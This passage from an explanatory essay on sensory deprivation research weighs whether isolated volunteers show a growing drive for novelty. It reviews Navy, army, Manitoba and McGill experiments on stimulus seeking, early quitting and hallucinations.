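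According to Zubek's summary of the Navy studies, the deprived men listened to the share-price reports more from test to test, while the controls listened less. The gap between the groups therefore widened both because the deprived men wanted the reports more and because the controls grew bored with them. The widening gap alone would not prove that the deprived men's wish for the reports grew, since the controls' boredom would have widened it even if the deprived men's listening had stayed the same.

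Early departures may also have skewed the results. Nineteen of the 40 deprived men asked to leave early, compared with one control, and the men who stayed in the dark for a seventh day may differ from those who left. How much a man listened on the first day, about six hours after isolation began, predicted whether he would later ask to leave. If the heavy listeners left, as seems likely, their departure would have lowered the deprived group's average on later days, and the true growth would be larger than the measured growth.

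The experiment is weaker evidence about what the men wanted. The controls had more variety, but they also had conversation, light and something to do. The stock report also let volunteers hear a human voice. A lonely volunteer would have had a reason to listen other than novelty, and loneliness should also grow over a week.

### Lights, tones and time off

Experiments with flashes and tones avoid the problem of the human voice. Zubek describes two from 1965, one by Zuckerman with eight hours of sensory deprivation and one by Goldstein with 24. In both, deprived people pressed a button for sights and sounds more often than control subjects did, and more often for sights than for sounds. People still preferred sights when Zuckerman and Haber tried to make the two kinds of stimulus psychologically equivalent, to test whether the sights had just been more interesting.

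These results count against the idea that deprived people only want company. If that were all they wanted, they should have had little interest in flashes of light, and sounds should have appealed to them at least as much as sights, since in a dark room people usually hear company before they see it. But the experiments do not rule out a wish for control. Pressing a button gives bored people something to do and lets them make something happen, which may be rewarding even if they care little about the lights.

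Rossi and Solomon rewarded subjects with a shorter session instead of stimulation. The subjects spent three hours in sensory deprivation and could press a button to reduce that time, although pressing did not let them out at once. According to Zubek, they pressed more when each press took off more time. So people will work to escape deprivation as well as to get stimulation during it.

Rossi and Solomon's result raises the main objection to treating growing stimulus seeking as evidence of a drive for novelty. Someone with a toothache may turn up the radio as the pain gets worse, but a lack of radio didn't cause the pain. Deprived volunteers have stiff backs, worries and nothing to take their minds off them. If their discomfort grows by the hour, any distraction should become more attractive, even if a shortage of novelty has nothing to do with the discomfort.

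The preference for unpredictable lights that Jones found only partly answers this objection. People who wanted a distraction might also choose random lights, because a sequence they cannot predict holds their attention longer. To distinguish a novelty drive from a wish for distraction, an experimenter has to vary discomfort separately from monotony. If pressing for lights is mainly a distraction, volunteers who are hungry or in mild pain should press more even in a lit room with plenty to look at, where a novelty drive would give them no reason to.

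### Whether people have had enough

If the wish for stimulation is a drive, satisfying it should weaken it for a while. Jones made a similar claim in a passage that Zubek quotes. He called the drive homeostatic because people exposed to either high or relatively low levels of information responded in ways that kept the information they received at an intermediate level. If so, people who have had too much information should look for less, just as people who have had too little look for more.

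Similarly, Sheldon (1969) found that when animals received more novel stimulation, they tended to go back to preferring familiar things. Sheldon took this as support for an optimal level of novelty, a hypothesis that, according to the paper, nobody had tested before. An optimal level would also help explain why animals approach new things in many laboratory studies but avoid them in many field studies.

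The listening experiments provide less evidence about satiation. In the seven-day Navy study, each man could hear at most three hours of stock reports in a week. That is far too little to make up for the rest of the week, so the deprived men's continued listening does not show that their wish was impossible to satisfy. The same problem applies to the McGill student who kept asking for the talk on alcohol. He heard it only about once every two hours, which may have been too little to satisfy even an ordinary wish for stimulation.

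A better test would measure what people do after a large supply of stimulation ends. Suppose a volunteer spends a day in the dark and then watches an hour of varied films. If he has a drive for novelty, he should press less for lights in the next hour than a volunteer who saw no films, just as a person who has eaten stays full for a while. If the films only took his mind off a sore back, his back will still be sore afterwards, and he should soon press as much as before. In either case he should press less during the films, so an experimenter has to measure what he does after they end.

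### New information or any sound

Even if deprivation creates a drive, it may be a drive for stimulation in general, not only for novelty. *Stimulation Drives*, an encyclopedia entry, distinguishes between a general drive for sensory stimuli, which grows stronger the longer someone goes without them, and a drive for changes in stimulation, and suggests that both may operate at once. Hearing a stock report could satisfy either drive. The report provides plenty of sound, and it also carries many bits of information because a naval recruit can hardly predict the next share price. But most recruits have no use for the prices and may simply enjoy the sound.

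Berlyne (1970), in *Curiosidad y exploracion*, the Spanish version of a 1966 article in Science, calls exploration specific when curiosity prompts it and diversive when people will take stimulation from any source. His own experiments illustrate the specific kind. He and his colleagues showed people a blurred picture and let them press a key to see a second picture. In preliminary results, a clear version of the same picture seemed to be a better reward than a clear picture of something else. If people wanted any new stimulation, the unrelated picture should have been as rewarding, but only the matching one resolved their uncertainty about the blur. Deprived volunteers have no such uncertainty to resolve, so their exploration is probably diversive.

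*Experienced entropy drives choice behavior in a boring decision-making task* (Seiler, Dan and colleagues, 2022) measured what people choose when nothing interests them. Participants pressed one of two buttons hundreds of times. Each press produced a picture of an ordinary object or, in another version, a recorded word. Neither button brought any reward or penalty. In the most lopsided version, one button always showed the same picture while the other drew on 449 different ones. Within a few dozen presses, people were choosing the varied button about 80 per cent of the time. The preference appeared in two laboratory groups of about 50 students each and, more weakly, among 40 people online.

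In a further experiment with 148 people, Seiler and colleagues varied how many pictures each button had. People preferred the more varied button much more strongly with eight pictures against one than with 64 against eight. This is surprising at first, because the ratio is eight to one in both cases. The difference in information is also 3 bits in both cases if one counts every picture in the library, since one picture carries 0 bits, eight equally likely pictures carry 3, and 64 carry 6.

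But people can judge a button only by the pictures they have seen. Suppose somebody has pressed each button ten times and the pictures come up at random. Ten pictures from a library of 64 will have an entropy of about 3.2 bits on average, because nearly all of them are different. Ten from a library of eight will have about 2.4 bits. The difference is only 0.8 bits, so the two buttons seem almost equally varied. A button that always shows the same picture has an entropy of zero, which is 2.4 bits less than the library of eight. Consistent with this, Seiler and colleagues found that the entropy of what a person had seen so far was a major predictor of the next choice.

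The experiment gives good evidence that people avoid monotony even when the alternative is almost worthless to them. Participants who reported more boredom also avoided the monotonous button more, though the correlation was modest (0.32). They described the task as unpleasant and unexciting, which resembled how they imagined boredom but not curiosity. Their descriptions fit Hebb's view that monotony leaves people with too little arousal better than Berlyne's suspicion that it raises arousal, although people's ratings measure arousal only indirectly.

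In the button-pressing experiment, people increasingly avoided the dull button over the first few dozen presses, and then their preference levelled off. The early increase may only reflect learning, because they had to find out which button was dull before they could avoid it. The experiment therefore does not test whether the wish for novelty grows with deprivation.

Variety also did not keep people from getting bored, which is harder to reconcile with a drive for information. Average ratings of boredom rose from 35 to 91 per cent during the task, and Seiler and colleagues report that they rose whichever options people chose. Participants who keep pressing the varied button see hundreds of different pictures, which amount to a great deal of information by the engineer's measure. If they were bored for lack of information in this sense, the pictures should have relieved their boredom. More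 plausibly, people use unpredictability to choose the less boring of two boring options, but need something meaningful or absorbing to stop being bored. Deprived volunteers might likewise prefer random lights to regular ones and still be miserable after a day of them.

### Sharper senses

Schultz also predicted that the senses would sharpen as stimulation became less varied, but Harper and Zubek's week-long test of flicker sensitivity found no sharpening of vision. Earlier studies show that the prediction's failure follows a pattern.

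Duda had previously found no change in flicker sensitivity after a week of darkness, while Gibby and colleagues had found an improvement after only three hours. Both results could be right if sensitivity rises early and then falls back, so Harper and Zubek tested their students after 3, 6 and 9 hours and at intervals until the end of the week. They found no early rise either. They then noticed that Gibby's deprived subjects had worn silent padded earphones throughout, so the experimenter had accidentally deprived them of sound as well as sight.

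In a separate study by Bross, prolonged sound deprivation improved people's sensitivity to flicker by about two cycles per second. Darkness improved touch, hearing and smell in the Manitoba experiments. So losing one sense may sharpen the others while leaving the deprived sense unchanged. Harper and Zubek compared this to the way structures become unusually sensitive after a surgeon cuts the nerve that supplied them, an explanation that doesn't require a drive for variety.

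The size and timing of the changes also fit a drive poorly. Some are large. Zubek cites a 42 per cent increase in sensitivity to pain after four days of sensory deprivation, and a 36 per cent increase in sensitivity to sweet and bitter tastes after one day of perceptual deprivation. But a week of perceptual deprivation made people less sensitive to pain, perhaps because constant noise dulls it. Most of the improvements in the other senses that followed a week of darkness were still there days after people could see again. If a lack of variety had sharpened the senses to restore a balance, one would expect them to return to normal fairly soon once variety came back, just as a hungry person does not stay hungry for days after he starts eating normally.

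This does not refute the button-pressing results, because people could work harder for stimulation the longer they go without it, whatever happens to their sense of touch. But it leaves Schultz's theory with little extra support from findings about the senses, and the case for a growing drive has to rest on what people do to obtain stimulation.

### A more decisive experiment

A stronger experiment would vary the hours of deprivation and the kind of stimulation people receive before the test. Suppose volunteers spend 6, 24 or 72 hours alone in a dark, quiet room. Some then receive an hour of stimulation, and an hour later all of them can press a button for new patterns of light. The table shows the expected results if each explanation were the main one.

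| What volunteers receive before the test | Drive for novelty | Relief by distraction | Loss of company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Pressing rises with the hours | Pressing rises as discomfort does | Little pressing for lights at any time |
| An hour of new patterns of light | Pressing falls and stays low for a while | Pressing soon returns to its old level | No change |
| An hour of patterns they know by heart | Pressing falls little | Pressing soon returns to its old level | No change |
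| An hour with a quiet, familiar companion | Pressing falls little | Pressing soon returns to its old level | A smaller wish for voices, little change for lights |

The second and third rows matter most. If new and familiar patterns reduce later pressing equally, people want stimulation but not necessarily novelty. If only new patterns reduce it, novelty better describes what people lacked.

The experimenter could separate a wish for novelty from a wish for control by pairing each volunteer with someone in another dark room who sees exactly the same lights but has no button. Both receive the same novelty, but only the volunteer decides when it comes. If the two are equally eager for new patterns afterwards, control added little. The experimenter should also give different groups different accounts of the effects of isolation, telling one that the first hours are the hardest. If volunteers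 who expect to settle down still press more each day, expectation would not easily explain the increase.

The experimenter would also need to make some volunteers uncomfortable in a way unrelated to monotony, such as by delaying a meal, and to keep measuring for a week or longer. Jones's straight line covers only two days, and the Navy group's week has only three measurements, so neither shows clearly whether the wish for stimulation keeps growing, levels off or fades as people get used to less.

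## Why some volunteers quit early and others found the conditions restful

People who sign up for longer experiments don't seem to drop out more often. Zubek reports that Zuckerman compared the long experiments in 1964 and found that about a third of volunteers left early, whether they had agreed to stay for 2, 4, 7 or 14 days. If lack of stimulation got harder to bear every hour, more people should have left the longer experiments early.

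If a third of volunteers quit an experiment within two days, about 18 per cent of those remaining leave each day. At that rate, only about 6 per cent would finish a fortnight, and fewer if each day were harder than the last. But about two-thirds of those who agreed to a fortnight finished. People who agree to a fortnight may be hardier than people who agree to two days, or those who cannot stand the conditions may leave early while the others settle down. Volunteers may also pace themselves to suit the length of stay they agreed to.

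### Quitting in the army, navy and Manitoba laboratories

Myers and colleagues ran one of the largest programmes for the Human Resources Research Office (HumRRO), a George Washington University organisation that worked for the United States Army. Between 1959 and 1961 they showed 551 soldiers small dark rooms, explained that volunteers would spend 96 hours alone in them, and asked each man privately whether he wanted to take part. 401 men agreed, and the researchers picked 176 of them at random to go in.

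The rooms were much more comfortable than the McGill cubicle. Each had a foam bed, a toilet, and a refrigerator stocked with water and a liquid diet. The men wore loose pyjamas instead of masks and cuffs, could walk about, and could leave whenever they asked. They had no watches or cigarettes, and the staff who listened over the intercom were not allowed to chat with them. Four short taped tests were the only interruptions. Since 65 of the 176 men still left early, the cuffs, electrodes and lamp were probably not the main reason people found the McGill cubicle so hard to bear.

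The table compares this programme with the army's small first study, the navy's week-long experiment with stock reports, and Zubek's work in Manitoba. It omits Jack Vernon's laboratory at Princeton, which kept volunteers in darkness and silence for one to three days, because there is no available count of those who left early.

| Experiment | Agreed stay | Conditions | Volunteers and reward | Left early |
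|---|---|---|---|---|
| First army study | 4 days | Dark room with fan noise, gloves, earplugs and a padded box for the head | 9 members of the research staff | 2 (22%) |
| Main army programme | 4 days | Dark, quiet room, with freedom to move | 176 soldiers with little to gain | 65 (37%) |
| Navy, deprived group | 7 days | Alone in a small, dark, quiet room | 40 volunteers | 19 (48%) |
| Navy, comparison group | 7 days | Lit quarters with recreational materials and an intercom | 20 volunteers | 1 (5%) |
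| Manitoba, one experiment | 7 days | Perceptual deprivation | 31 men | 13 (42%) |
| Manitoba, whole programme | Up to 14 days | Mostly sensory or perceptual deprivation | Over 500 volunteers, paid $100 to $125 a week | About a third |

The first army study had only nine people, so its low rate means little. One more departure would have raised it to 33 per cent. Money doesn't seem to have mattered much. According to Canada's History, Zubek paid his volunteers a considerable amount for a student at the time, yet they left about as often as the soldiers did.

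The navy experiment is more informative because it had a comparison group. All but one of the men in that group stayed, so a week's confinement alone rarely makes people leave.

Myers and colleagues also recorded the day each soldier left. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows the share of the remaining men who left that day.

| Day | Men still inside at the start | Left that day | Share |
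|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 176 | 10 | 6% |
| 2 | 166 | 17 | 10% |
| 3 | 149 | 24 | 16% |
| 4 | 125 | 14 | 11% |

The rise over the first three days is what we would expect if the wish for stimulation grew with time. The fall on the fourth day may mean that the least tolerant men had already left, or that the others could hold on because the end was near. The differences between days are small enough that they could plausibly be due to chance. In Manitoba, where most people had agreed to stay longer, those who quit usually did so before the third day.

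The rate also depends on who volunteers. Men who refused to take part often said they were too restless, disliked the dark or feared they would not last. The rate for the whole group would have been about 54 per cent if all 150 of them had gone in and left early, and about 27 per cent if none had. The true rate for these soldiers is probably nearer 54 per cent.

The volunteers may also have been unusually fond of new experiences. They scored somewhat higher than the refusers on a questionnaire about the wish for change, although the two groups did not differ consistently across the programme. Four days in a soundproof room could appeal to people who like novelty because it is itself a new experience, and many of the men wanted to see how they would react.

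### What the leavers said, and what the others did

Most of the soldiers who left early blamed boredom and restlessness. Almost all complained that they could not sleep any more. They said that time passed much more slowly than they had expected and that they could not tell how much remained. Some had headaches or sore backs. Others found the darkness or silence oppressive, ran out of things to think about, or could not get certain thoughts out of their minds.

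Many volunteers found it difficult to decide to leave and felt guilty about it, and quite a few tried to withdraw their request after asking to be let out. Some were surprised when the experimenter arrived, saying they must have asked in their sleep. A request to leave may therefore reflect a short period of distress as much as a steadily growing need.

For many of the men who stayed, the experience seems to have been unpleasant but bearable. They spent nearly all their time on the bed, and few carried out their plans to exercise. Some passed the time with pleasant memories, but many had unpleasant or frightening thoughts that they could not stop. On a scale of 15 words and phrases describing stress, the average rating of all the isolated soldiers fell between "indifferent" and "timid". Half of them said they would volunteer for a second term, compared with seven in eight of the soldiers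 who had lived normally during the experiment.

Sleep made the start easier. Potter recorded eight people's brain waves, eye movements and muscle activity during perceptual deprivation and found that they slept much more than usual at first, then gradually returned to normal by about the fourth day. In the first army study, many of the staff deliberately slept too little the weekend before, and some exercised in their rooms to make themselves tired again. The man who left after two days had been ill and spent much of the preceding days in bed, so he probably had less sleep to catch up on.

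Long sleep makes it harder to tell how long anyone was deprived. A soldier who sleeps for 16 hours on the first day spends only eight hours awake with nothing to do. His wish for stimulation may seem to grow on the second day only because he is awake for more of it. The same problem affects the army's measurements of restlessness, taken with a movement detector wired to the bed springs. Among 23 men who stayed for all four days, daytime movement increased from one day to the next. Less daytime sleep may explain part of this increase, though dropouts cannot.

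Not knowing the time seems to have been hard in itself. After four hours, soldiers who later left thought on average that nearly eight hours had passed, while those who stayed overestimated by only about an hour. Hebb's students were still content after four hours, so this difference probably appeared before any large need for novelty had built up. The staff in the first army study had better clues to the time. They could hear trucks and aircraft by day, feel the room cool at night, and in some rooms see pinholes of light. They said it helped a great deal to watch for these clues and work out how much of their stay had passed. Zubek also cites an Australian experiment in which people floating in water coped better when the experimenter told them how much time had gone by.

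Clues about how much time remains are information, so they might partly satisfy a drive for novelty. But a volunteer who knows that only ten hours remain can also plan, which a random flash of light would not help him do.

### Exercise, confinement and temperament

Zubek ran his isolation laboratory at the University of Manitoba from 1959. Its translucent plastic dome could provide either darkness and silence or constant light and noise. Many projects strictly banned walking about, sitting up, singing and whistling, and staff watched the volunteers on closed-circuit television. Zubek tried the dome himself first. He spent ten days in darkness and silence and, the next year, nearly fifteen days in perceptual deprivation.

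About a third of volunteers quit early, even when the laboratory changed several conditions that ought to affect quitting. The proportion was about the same for sensory and perceptual deprivation, and whether or not tests interrupted the stay. In one week-long experiment, physical exercises prevented almost all of the usual decline in thinking and coordination and halved the slowing of volunteers' brain rhythms, but people left just as often.

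These results count against the idea that people quit because of low arousal, at least if brain rhythms are a good measure of arousal. A week of perceptual deprivation slowed the rhythms more than a week of darkness and silence did, but did not make more people quit. The results also suggest that lack of exercise is not the main reason for quitting, although complete immobility was harder to tolerate. Zubek built a coffin-like box that held people's heads, arms and legs still, and few could stand more than twelve hours in it. Gordon Winocur, a research assistant, lasted about an hour and a half and later called it "horrible, really uncomfortable".

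Confinement by itself can produce some of the distress that people associate with deprivation. Another week-long Manitoba experiment compared people in perceptual deprivation with two other groups. One group lived in a decorated room with books, radio, television and visitors. The other had the same room without visitors, and had background music and a viewer with hundreds of slides instead of the radio and television. Confinement alone produced restlessness, worry and trouble thinking, though these were more frequent in people who were also isolated or deprived.

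People also seem able to bear a week without normal vision in better surroundings. Harper (1973), in *Changes in Critical Flicker Frequency During One Week of Binocular Deprivation*, the thesis version of the flicker experiment, reports measurements from all 36 students up to the end of the week and does not mention replacing anyone who left, so probably few or none did. If students living in pairs with a radio can go a week without normal vision but soldiers alone in the dark often cannot last four days, a lack of things to see explains only part of the quitting. But conversation and radio offer both novelty and company, and this experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

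Personality tests have predicted poorly who would leave. Zubek lists measures of anxiety, introversion and sensation seeking, none of which significantly distinguished the people who finished from those who quit. People who crave new sensations should find monotony hardest to bear, so the failure of the sensation-seeking measure is a problem for a theory that explains quitting by a drive for novelty. But a questionnaire about exciting activities may be a poor measure of how much stimulation someone needs in an empty room.

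Adrenaline levels were a better clue in the Manitoba experiment, where 13 of 31 men quit early. The men who quit had unusually low levels beforehand and still had them six months later. Among those who left after the second day, adrenaline also rose sharply before they quit, whereas the 18 who finished had levels similar to those of men who had not been deprived. So the finishers may have been under less physical stress, rather than forcing themselves through the same amount. The sample was small, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

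Zubek also suggests that culture matters. In one Japanese experiment, all 23 men completed 18 hours of perceptual deprivation. This is weak evidence, because only 6 per cent of the American soldiers left in the first 24 hours, and at that rate nobody would leave a group of 23 about a quarter of the time. Later Japanese experiments are stronger evidence because they lasted one or two days and quitting was still rare. Zubek wonders whether the volunteers feared losing face. If so, they may have disliked the conditions as much as the Americans did but been more reluctant to quit.

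### Orne and Scheibe's panic button

Orne and Scheibe tested whether a frightening introduction could produce the symptoms of sensory deprivation without any deprivation. They recruited 20 male college students for an experiment on "meaning deprivation", paid them two dollars an hour, and assigned them alternately to two groups of ten.

Both groups spent four hours alone in the same small, well-lit room, without knowing how long they would be there. The room had two comfortable chairs, a desk, a sandwich and iced water. The students could move about, and they could hear voices, cars and birdsong. They could also add up numbers on some 2,000 sheets of paper. An experimenter watched through a window, and a microphone recorded what they said.

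An experimenter in a white coat asked one group of students about dizziness and fainting, with a tray of drugs and instruments labelled "Emergency Tray" beside him. He had them sign a release form and told them that a doctor was at hand. In the room he showed them a red button marked "Emergency Alarm", which set off a loud alarm and would get them out. With the other group he wore ordinary clothes and told them they were only a comparison group for a deprivation experiment. They had no tray, form or alarm, and could knock on the window to leave. Both groups heard that hallucinations, disorientation and trouble concentrating were not unusual, so they differed mainly in how much reason they had to take the warning seriously.

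Orne and Scheibe used ten tests that had shown effects in earlier deprivation experiments. The tests covered memory, coordination, logic, illusions and the perception of shapes and sizes, and produced 14 scores. The alarmed group differed in the predicted direction on 13 of them. Six of the differences were statistically significant at a lenient ten per cent level, where one or two would be expected by chance.

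The alarmed students also reported more symptoms, such as wavering walls, trouble concentrating and fear that everyone had forgotten them. After the first hour they became restless and complained, while most of the comparison group rested or calmly added numbers. This evidence is weaker than the test scores because the experimenter who judged the students' behaviour knew which group each student was in.

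One student in each group left early, so the experiment did not show that alarming cues make people quit. The student in the group given alarming cues pressed the button and gave "disorganization of senses" as one of his reasons. The student in the comparison group was upset and knocked on the window three minutes before the end. Ten people per group are too few to detect a moderate difference in quitting, and four hours may be too short for one to appear.

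Neither group was deprived, so the experiment cannot show how much expectation adds to the effects of several days of deprivation. Orne and Scheibe also had no third group that received no special introduction, so they could not tell how much of the difference came from alarming one group and how much from reassuring the other.

Myers and colleagues checked the role of expectation differently. They put 120 other soldiers in the dark rooms for half an hour, described the four-day stay, and asked them to predict how it would feel. The men predicted the overall mood of isolated soldiers well, but of 23 specific areas, such as loneliness, hunger and vivid dreams, they judged only 5 correctly and were plainly wrong about 8. So the soldiers in isolation were probably not just reporting what anyone would expect. But general unpleasantness is easy to predict, and it may matter more than the details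 to someone deciding whether to leave.

### An hour in a flotation tank

Supporters of REST point out that people now choose to lie in the dark and say they feel better for it. Marazziti and colleagues review flotation REST, in which people float in dark, soundproof tanks of salt water, typically for half an hour to several hours. They link these sessions with less anxiety, greater awareness of sensations inside the body and a stronger sense of well-being, apparently because the body's stress response calms down. They do not combine the results into an average effect.

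Flotation customers get a rest from work, a warm bath and an hour without interruptions as well as darkness, and they usually know they are supposed to relax. Comparing the session with a normal day would therefore not show whether darkness caused the benefit. A better comparison group would spend the same hour lying comfortably in a lit room, with an equally convincing promise that it would do them good. Flotation customers have chosen to be there, so their reactions are weak evidence about people who would never volunteer.

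Earlier water experiments show how much the arrangement matters. In the 1950s and 1960s, researchers had people float naked in a large tank of slowly flowing water at 34.5 degrees Celsius, wearing an opaque mask and keeping completely still. According to Zubek, no one could bear it for longer than about eight hours. This is consistent with the pleasant results from an hour in a flotation tank, because an experience people enjoy at first can become intolerable after several hours.

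A drive for novelty is consistent with both experiences, because it would make an hour of darkness restful but a day of it miserable. In the earlier model, discomfort is the square of the deficit. Suppose a person arrives after a hectic day with three units more novelty than they want, and loses one unit for every hour in the tank. Discomfort starts at 9, falls to 0 after three hours, returns to 9 after six, and reaches 441 after 24.

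Flotation trials are good evidence against the claim that low stimulation is always unpleasant, but weak evidence that people adapt to it, because a session ends before most people would need to. Even in the army's dark rooms, only 10 of 176 men left on the first day. Longer stays are more relevant to adaptation, and Zubek reports that previous experience of isolation helps people tolerate long periods. But experienced people also know what to expect, so this finding fits the expectation account equally well.

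### How much quitting a drive for novelty could explain

In the navy's two groups, 48 per cent and 5 per cent of volunteers quit early, so a need for variety could explain roughly 43 percentage points of quitting at most. The real figure is probably lower, because the groups differed in more than variety. Loneliness, idleness, dislike of the dark and knowing that one has been given the harder task must surely explain some of the gap.

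The reasons volunteers gave for quitting lend some support to a drive for novelty. Soldiers complained of boredom far more than of fear or illness, even though they had comfortable beds and could move about. But people who lacked activity and company, rather than novelty, would probably also call themselves bored. The men who quit early reported more loneliness, as well as more tedium, than those who stayed.

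Whether someone quits also seems to depend on much besides the strength of the need. A drive might make nearly everyone uncomfortable without determining who leaves, just as everyone gets hungry during a fast but only some people break it. The length of the fast, the reason for it and the embarrassment of giving up would all affect who does. This would explain why exercise, interruptions and the type of deprivation made so little difference, and why about a third of volunteers left whether they had promised two days or fourteen.

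## Whether hallucinations make up for missing stimulation

Someone with a drive for novelty who can find nothing new might start to imagine things. The hallucinations at McGill seem to fit this idea, because the students had nothing to look at and many of them saw patterns, objects and whole scenes. If hallucinations make up for missing novelty, they should appear when people lack novelty of any kind, fade when people get some, and reduce people's desire for outside stimulation.

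The evidence mostly suggests that hallucinations come from losing patterned vision rather than from a general lack of stimulation. People who lose patterned vision tend to hallucinate even if they have plenty of other stimulation.

### What the students saw, and when

Nine of Doane's 13 cubicle students reported hallucinations. The students usually first noticed the images with their eyes closed, and the images seemed to be in front of their eyes rather than in their imagination. The simplest were patches of light, streaks and thin lines. Then came repeated patterns like wallpaper, then objects such as animals, ships or printed words, and finally scenes such as landscapes and groups of people. Students who saw complex images had usually seen simple ones first. All nine said they had never seen anything like this while fully awake.

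The students had little control over the images. When Doane asked them to see a particular object, they rarely managed it, though they often saw something similar. One tried to see a bottle of beer and saw an empty bottle upside down. So the students were not just daydreaming to pass the time, although an involuntary process could still have made up for the missing stimulation.

The first reports came after 30.6 hours on average, but the times ranged from half an hour to 55 hours. Doane also reviewed the records of the 29 students in the earlier McGill studies. Four were confident that they had not hallucinated, and seven could not say when they had seen things or whether they had been awake. The other 18 first reported images after 33 hours on average. The table groups these 18 by how long they stayed, using the times Doane lists.

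| Length of stay | Students | Earliest first report | Median first report | Latest first report | Students who saw complex images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 to 53 hours | 5 | 11 hours | 17 hours | 43 hours | 2 |
| 63 to 80 hours | 7 | 9 hours | 16.5 hours | 34 hours | 6 |
| 91 to 135 hours | 6 | 34 hours | 63 hours | 85 hours | 2 |

More people hallucinate the longer they stay. Nine of the 18 had seen something within 24 hours, and 14 had within 48. If the experimenters had let everyone out after a day, they would have counted half as many hallucinators among the same people. The average time of onset also underestimates how long images take to develop, because it leaves out students who would have seen their first image later but left before then.

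But some people may not hallucinate even during a long stay. Of the four students outside Doane's nine, three reported no images, although they stayed at least 92 hours, much longer than any of the nine took to first report them. The fourth lay in darkness until near the end of his stay and saw images only after the darkness ended.

### Light without pattern

Psychologists call a uniform field of light a ganzfeld, German for "whole field". The translucent mask at McGill produced one that lasted for days.

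The four students who wore only the mask provide the best test of whether boredom causes hallucinations. They had plenty to do, yet two hallucinated. One saw his first images on a walk outdoors, where he had company, exercise and changing sounds. Four people are too few to show whether the cubicle makes hallucinations more common, but these two cases show that people can hallucinate without being confined or deprived of novelty.

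Doane also put five students who were hallucinating persistently in complete darkness. All five said that the images became more vivid for the first few minutes. In three, the images then disappeared within two hours, and in the other two they faded greatly. If the images made up for missing stimulation, one would expect them to continue or get stronger, because darkness gives people even less to see than diffuse light does.

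He tried the reverse with two students who had spent nearly their whole stay in darkness. Both reported hallucinations almost as soon as he gave them the translucent mask. The light was a change after days in the dark, so if a drive for novelty produced the hallucinations, they would have been less likely at that moment.

The students who hallucinated also saw more images when they were active or physically uncomfortable, and some saw their first images at such times. If the images relieved monotony, they should have been most common in the dullest hours. Doane concluded that a general rise in arousal makes hallucinations more likely in someone who has lost patterned vision. However, people who hallucinate after losing their sight often do so when drowsy, which suggests the opposite. Even so, the students' results make low arousal an unlikely explanation for what they saw.

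### Ten minutes in the dark

Doane told students entering the cubicle to report any "visual images" that might appear. Myers and Murphy (1960), in *Reported Visual Sensation During Brief Exposure to Reduced Sensory Input*, tested how much such instructions matter. Eighty army trainees put on opaque goggles and lay on a bed for ten minutes, then had up to 15 minutes to describe what they saw.

According to HumRRO's collected papers, the experimenters told half the men that everyone has visual sensations in the dark because of the way the eye works, and the other half that psychiatric patients claim to have them. The men given the encouraging instructions reported 15.9 sensations on average, compared with 7.7 for the others, and their descriptions were more complex. A further group, asked only to describe anything they saw, fell about midway between the two.

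Myers and Murphy could not tell whether the encouraged men saw more or were just more willing to mention what they saw. Also, 19 of the 40 men given the discouraging instructions said afterwards that those instructions had led them to expect visual sensations.

The experiment shows that people can report seeing things after very little deprivation. Of the 80 men, 55 said the objects seemed to be outside them, and 42 said the objects seemed real rather than imagined. HumRRO's researchers thought the reports were about as complex as those from the long isolation studies, which had generally not asked a comparison group what they saw. Without such a group, nobody can tell how many of the McGill images the cubicle caused and how many the students would have reported after ten minutes with their eyes covered.

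The two kinds of experience may still differ. Forty-four of the trainees had noticed similar sensations before, perhaps while falling asleep, whereas Doane's students said theirs were new. Also, just mentioning a chair was enough for a trainee to count as having seen an object, while the McGill images often filled the whole field of view and went on for much of the day.

Longer stays in the dark produced less hallucination than the McGill results might suggest. Myers and Murphy describe 15 members of their research staff who lived in dark rooms, some for up to four days. Flashes of light were fairly common, and one man compared them to "a projector on the blink". Only a few people saw complex images, and nobody took them for real. Myers and Murphy thought these results were roughly comparable to those from Vernon's laboratory at Princeton.

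The weak results in dark rooms fit Doane's finding that diffuse light encourages hallucinations. But a few of the HumRRO researchers tried frosted goggles, which let in diffuse light, and still saw nothing compelling. Myers and Murphy don't give the length of this trial, so it may have been too short to produce images that took McGill students a day or more to develop. The researchers knew about the McGill hallucinations, which should have made them readier to see things, but they may also have wanted to appear unaffected.

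Some meditators see lights in ordinary surroundings. For *A phenomenology of meditation-induced light experiences* (2014), Lindahl, Kaplan and colleagues interviewed 28 Buddhist meditators who had had unexpected or significant experiences. Nine mentioned lights without prompting, including coloured globes, white spots and a "curtain of light". None had been on a retreat that deliberately used darkness. Lindahl and colleagues suggest that concentrating on one thing while reducing stimulation has effects similar to sensory deprivation. Buddhist texts also describe such lights as signs of progress, so meditators have a reason to notice and remember them.

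Expectation cannot easily explain all the changes in the McGill students' vision. When they took off their masks, the room shimmered and flat surfaces seemed to bend. Doane tested for this bending in six people, three from the cubicle and three who had worn only the mask. Each moved a set of vertical threads until they seemed to stand in a straight row. Five had said that flat surfaces looked curved, and they misplaced the threads in the direction that would cancel the curve. The sixth had seen no curve, and his settings hardly changed. A student who wanted to please the experimenter would have had to work out which way to misplace the threads. The test measured distortions rather than hallucinations, and Doane wasn't sure how closely the two are related, but it shows that losing patterned vision changes how people see.

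### How the visual system could produce images

Doane's explanation came from research on damaged nerves. According to the physiologist Walter Cannon's law of denervation, cells that lose their normal nerve supply become unusually sensitive to the signals that still reach them. Doane proposed that a healthy visual system becomes similarly sensitive when it receives no patterns.

A version of this explanation that draws on later research has four steps:

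1. Cells in the visual areas of the brain normally respond to edges, shapes and objects. Behind a translucent mask, many of them have almost nothing to respond to, and they fire less.
2. Over hours or days, these cells become easier to excite, which brings their firing back towards its usual rate. Biologists call this homeostatic plasticity.
3. Weak or random signals that would once have had little effect now set off cells and their neighbours.
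4. Years of seeing have linked the cells that respond to parts of the same thing. The activity therefore tends to settle into familiar combinations, and the person sees a pattern, a face or a landscape.

Doane thought this could also explain why simple images usually come first. Cells close to the break in a chain of nerves become more sensitive sooner than cells further along. The areas that handle lines and patches of light should therefore change before those that handle objects and scenes. In 1955 nobody had shown that cells in the cortex become more sensitive in this way, but biologists have since observed it in animals that lost sensory input.

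Patients with covered eyes provided similar evidence long before the McGill experiments. Doane describes reports from 1863 onwards of people who became confused and hallucinated after eye surgery, usually a few nights after doctors bandaged their eyes. Doctors found they could prevent many of these episodes by uncovering the good eye, letting patients get up, or giving them company and a change of scene. These measures restored different combinations of sight, movement, company and novelty, so their success fits several explanations. Most of the patients were also old and had just had an operation.

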